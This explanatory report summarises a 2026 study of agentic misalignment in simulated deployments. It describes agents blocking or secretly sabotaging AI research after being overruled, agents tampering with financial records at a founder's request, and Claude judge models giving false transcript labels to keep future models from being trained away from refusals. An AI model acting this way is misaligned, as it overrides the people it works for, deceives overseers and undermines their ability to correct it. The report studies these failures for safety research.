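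Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Opus 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated deployments and found them in models from several companies. The scenarios included secret sabotage of AI research, help with fraud, false labels on transcripts, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

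In the sabotage scenario, an agent objects to an experiment that would remove an AI's ability to report on its internal states, and the project leader overrules the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude models never hid their interference, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 5, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.

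In a fraud scenario, a company founder asks the agent to alter financial records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with them in all 20 runs, GPT-5.4 in 17, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These rates don't show which company's training methods work better, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adapted each scenario to some of the models.

The sabotage case shows that an agent with strong values may act on them against the people it works for, when it should object or decline. Refusal training largely avoids this risk. Good values therefore need to include respect for human decisions, and that respect also has to last through the run.

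The clearest evidence of this conflict comes from a single-turn task. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to judge transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction. It had not, but the researchers warned the judge in the prompt that transcripts labelled as not following the instruction would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way.

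| Judge | Wrong label when the truth would discourage such refusals | Wrong label when the truth would not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 3% |

The other Claude judges gave wrong labels in 62% to 83% of cases under the first condition, while models from other companies did so in 1% to 14%. The team chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison between companies is unfair. Comparing each Claude model with itself across conditions is still sound, since only the stated use of the label changed. A stricter definition of the labels reduced the errors to between 7% and 23%, often because the judges openly declined to answer.

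Length played no part in this failure, so better memory or longer training examples wouldn't fix it. The failure also complicates character training, which often relies on Claude models to write, revise or score the examples. Khursheed and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reward answers that followed their constitutions, and that model mislabelled 82% of the transcripts here. They checked their main results with other judge models, which is a sensible precaution when the judge may share the character being tested.
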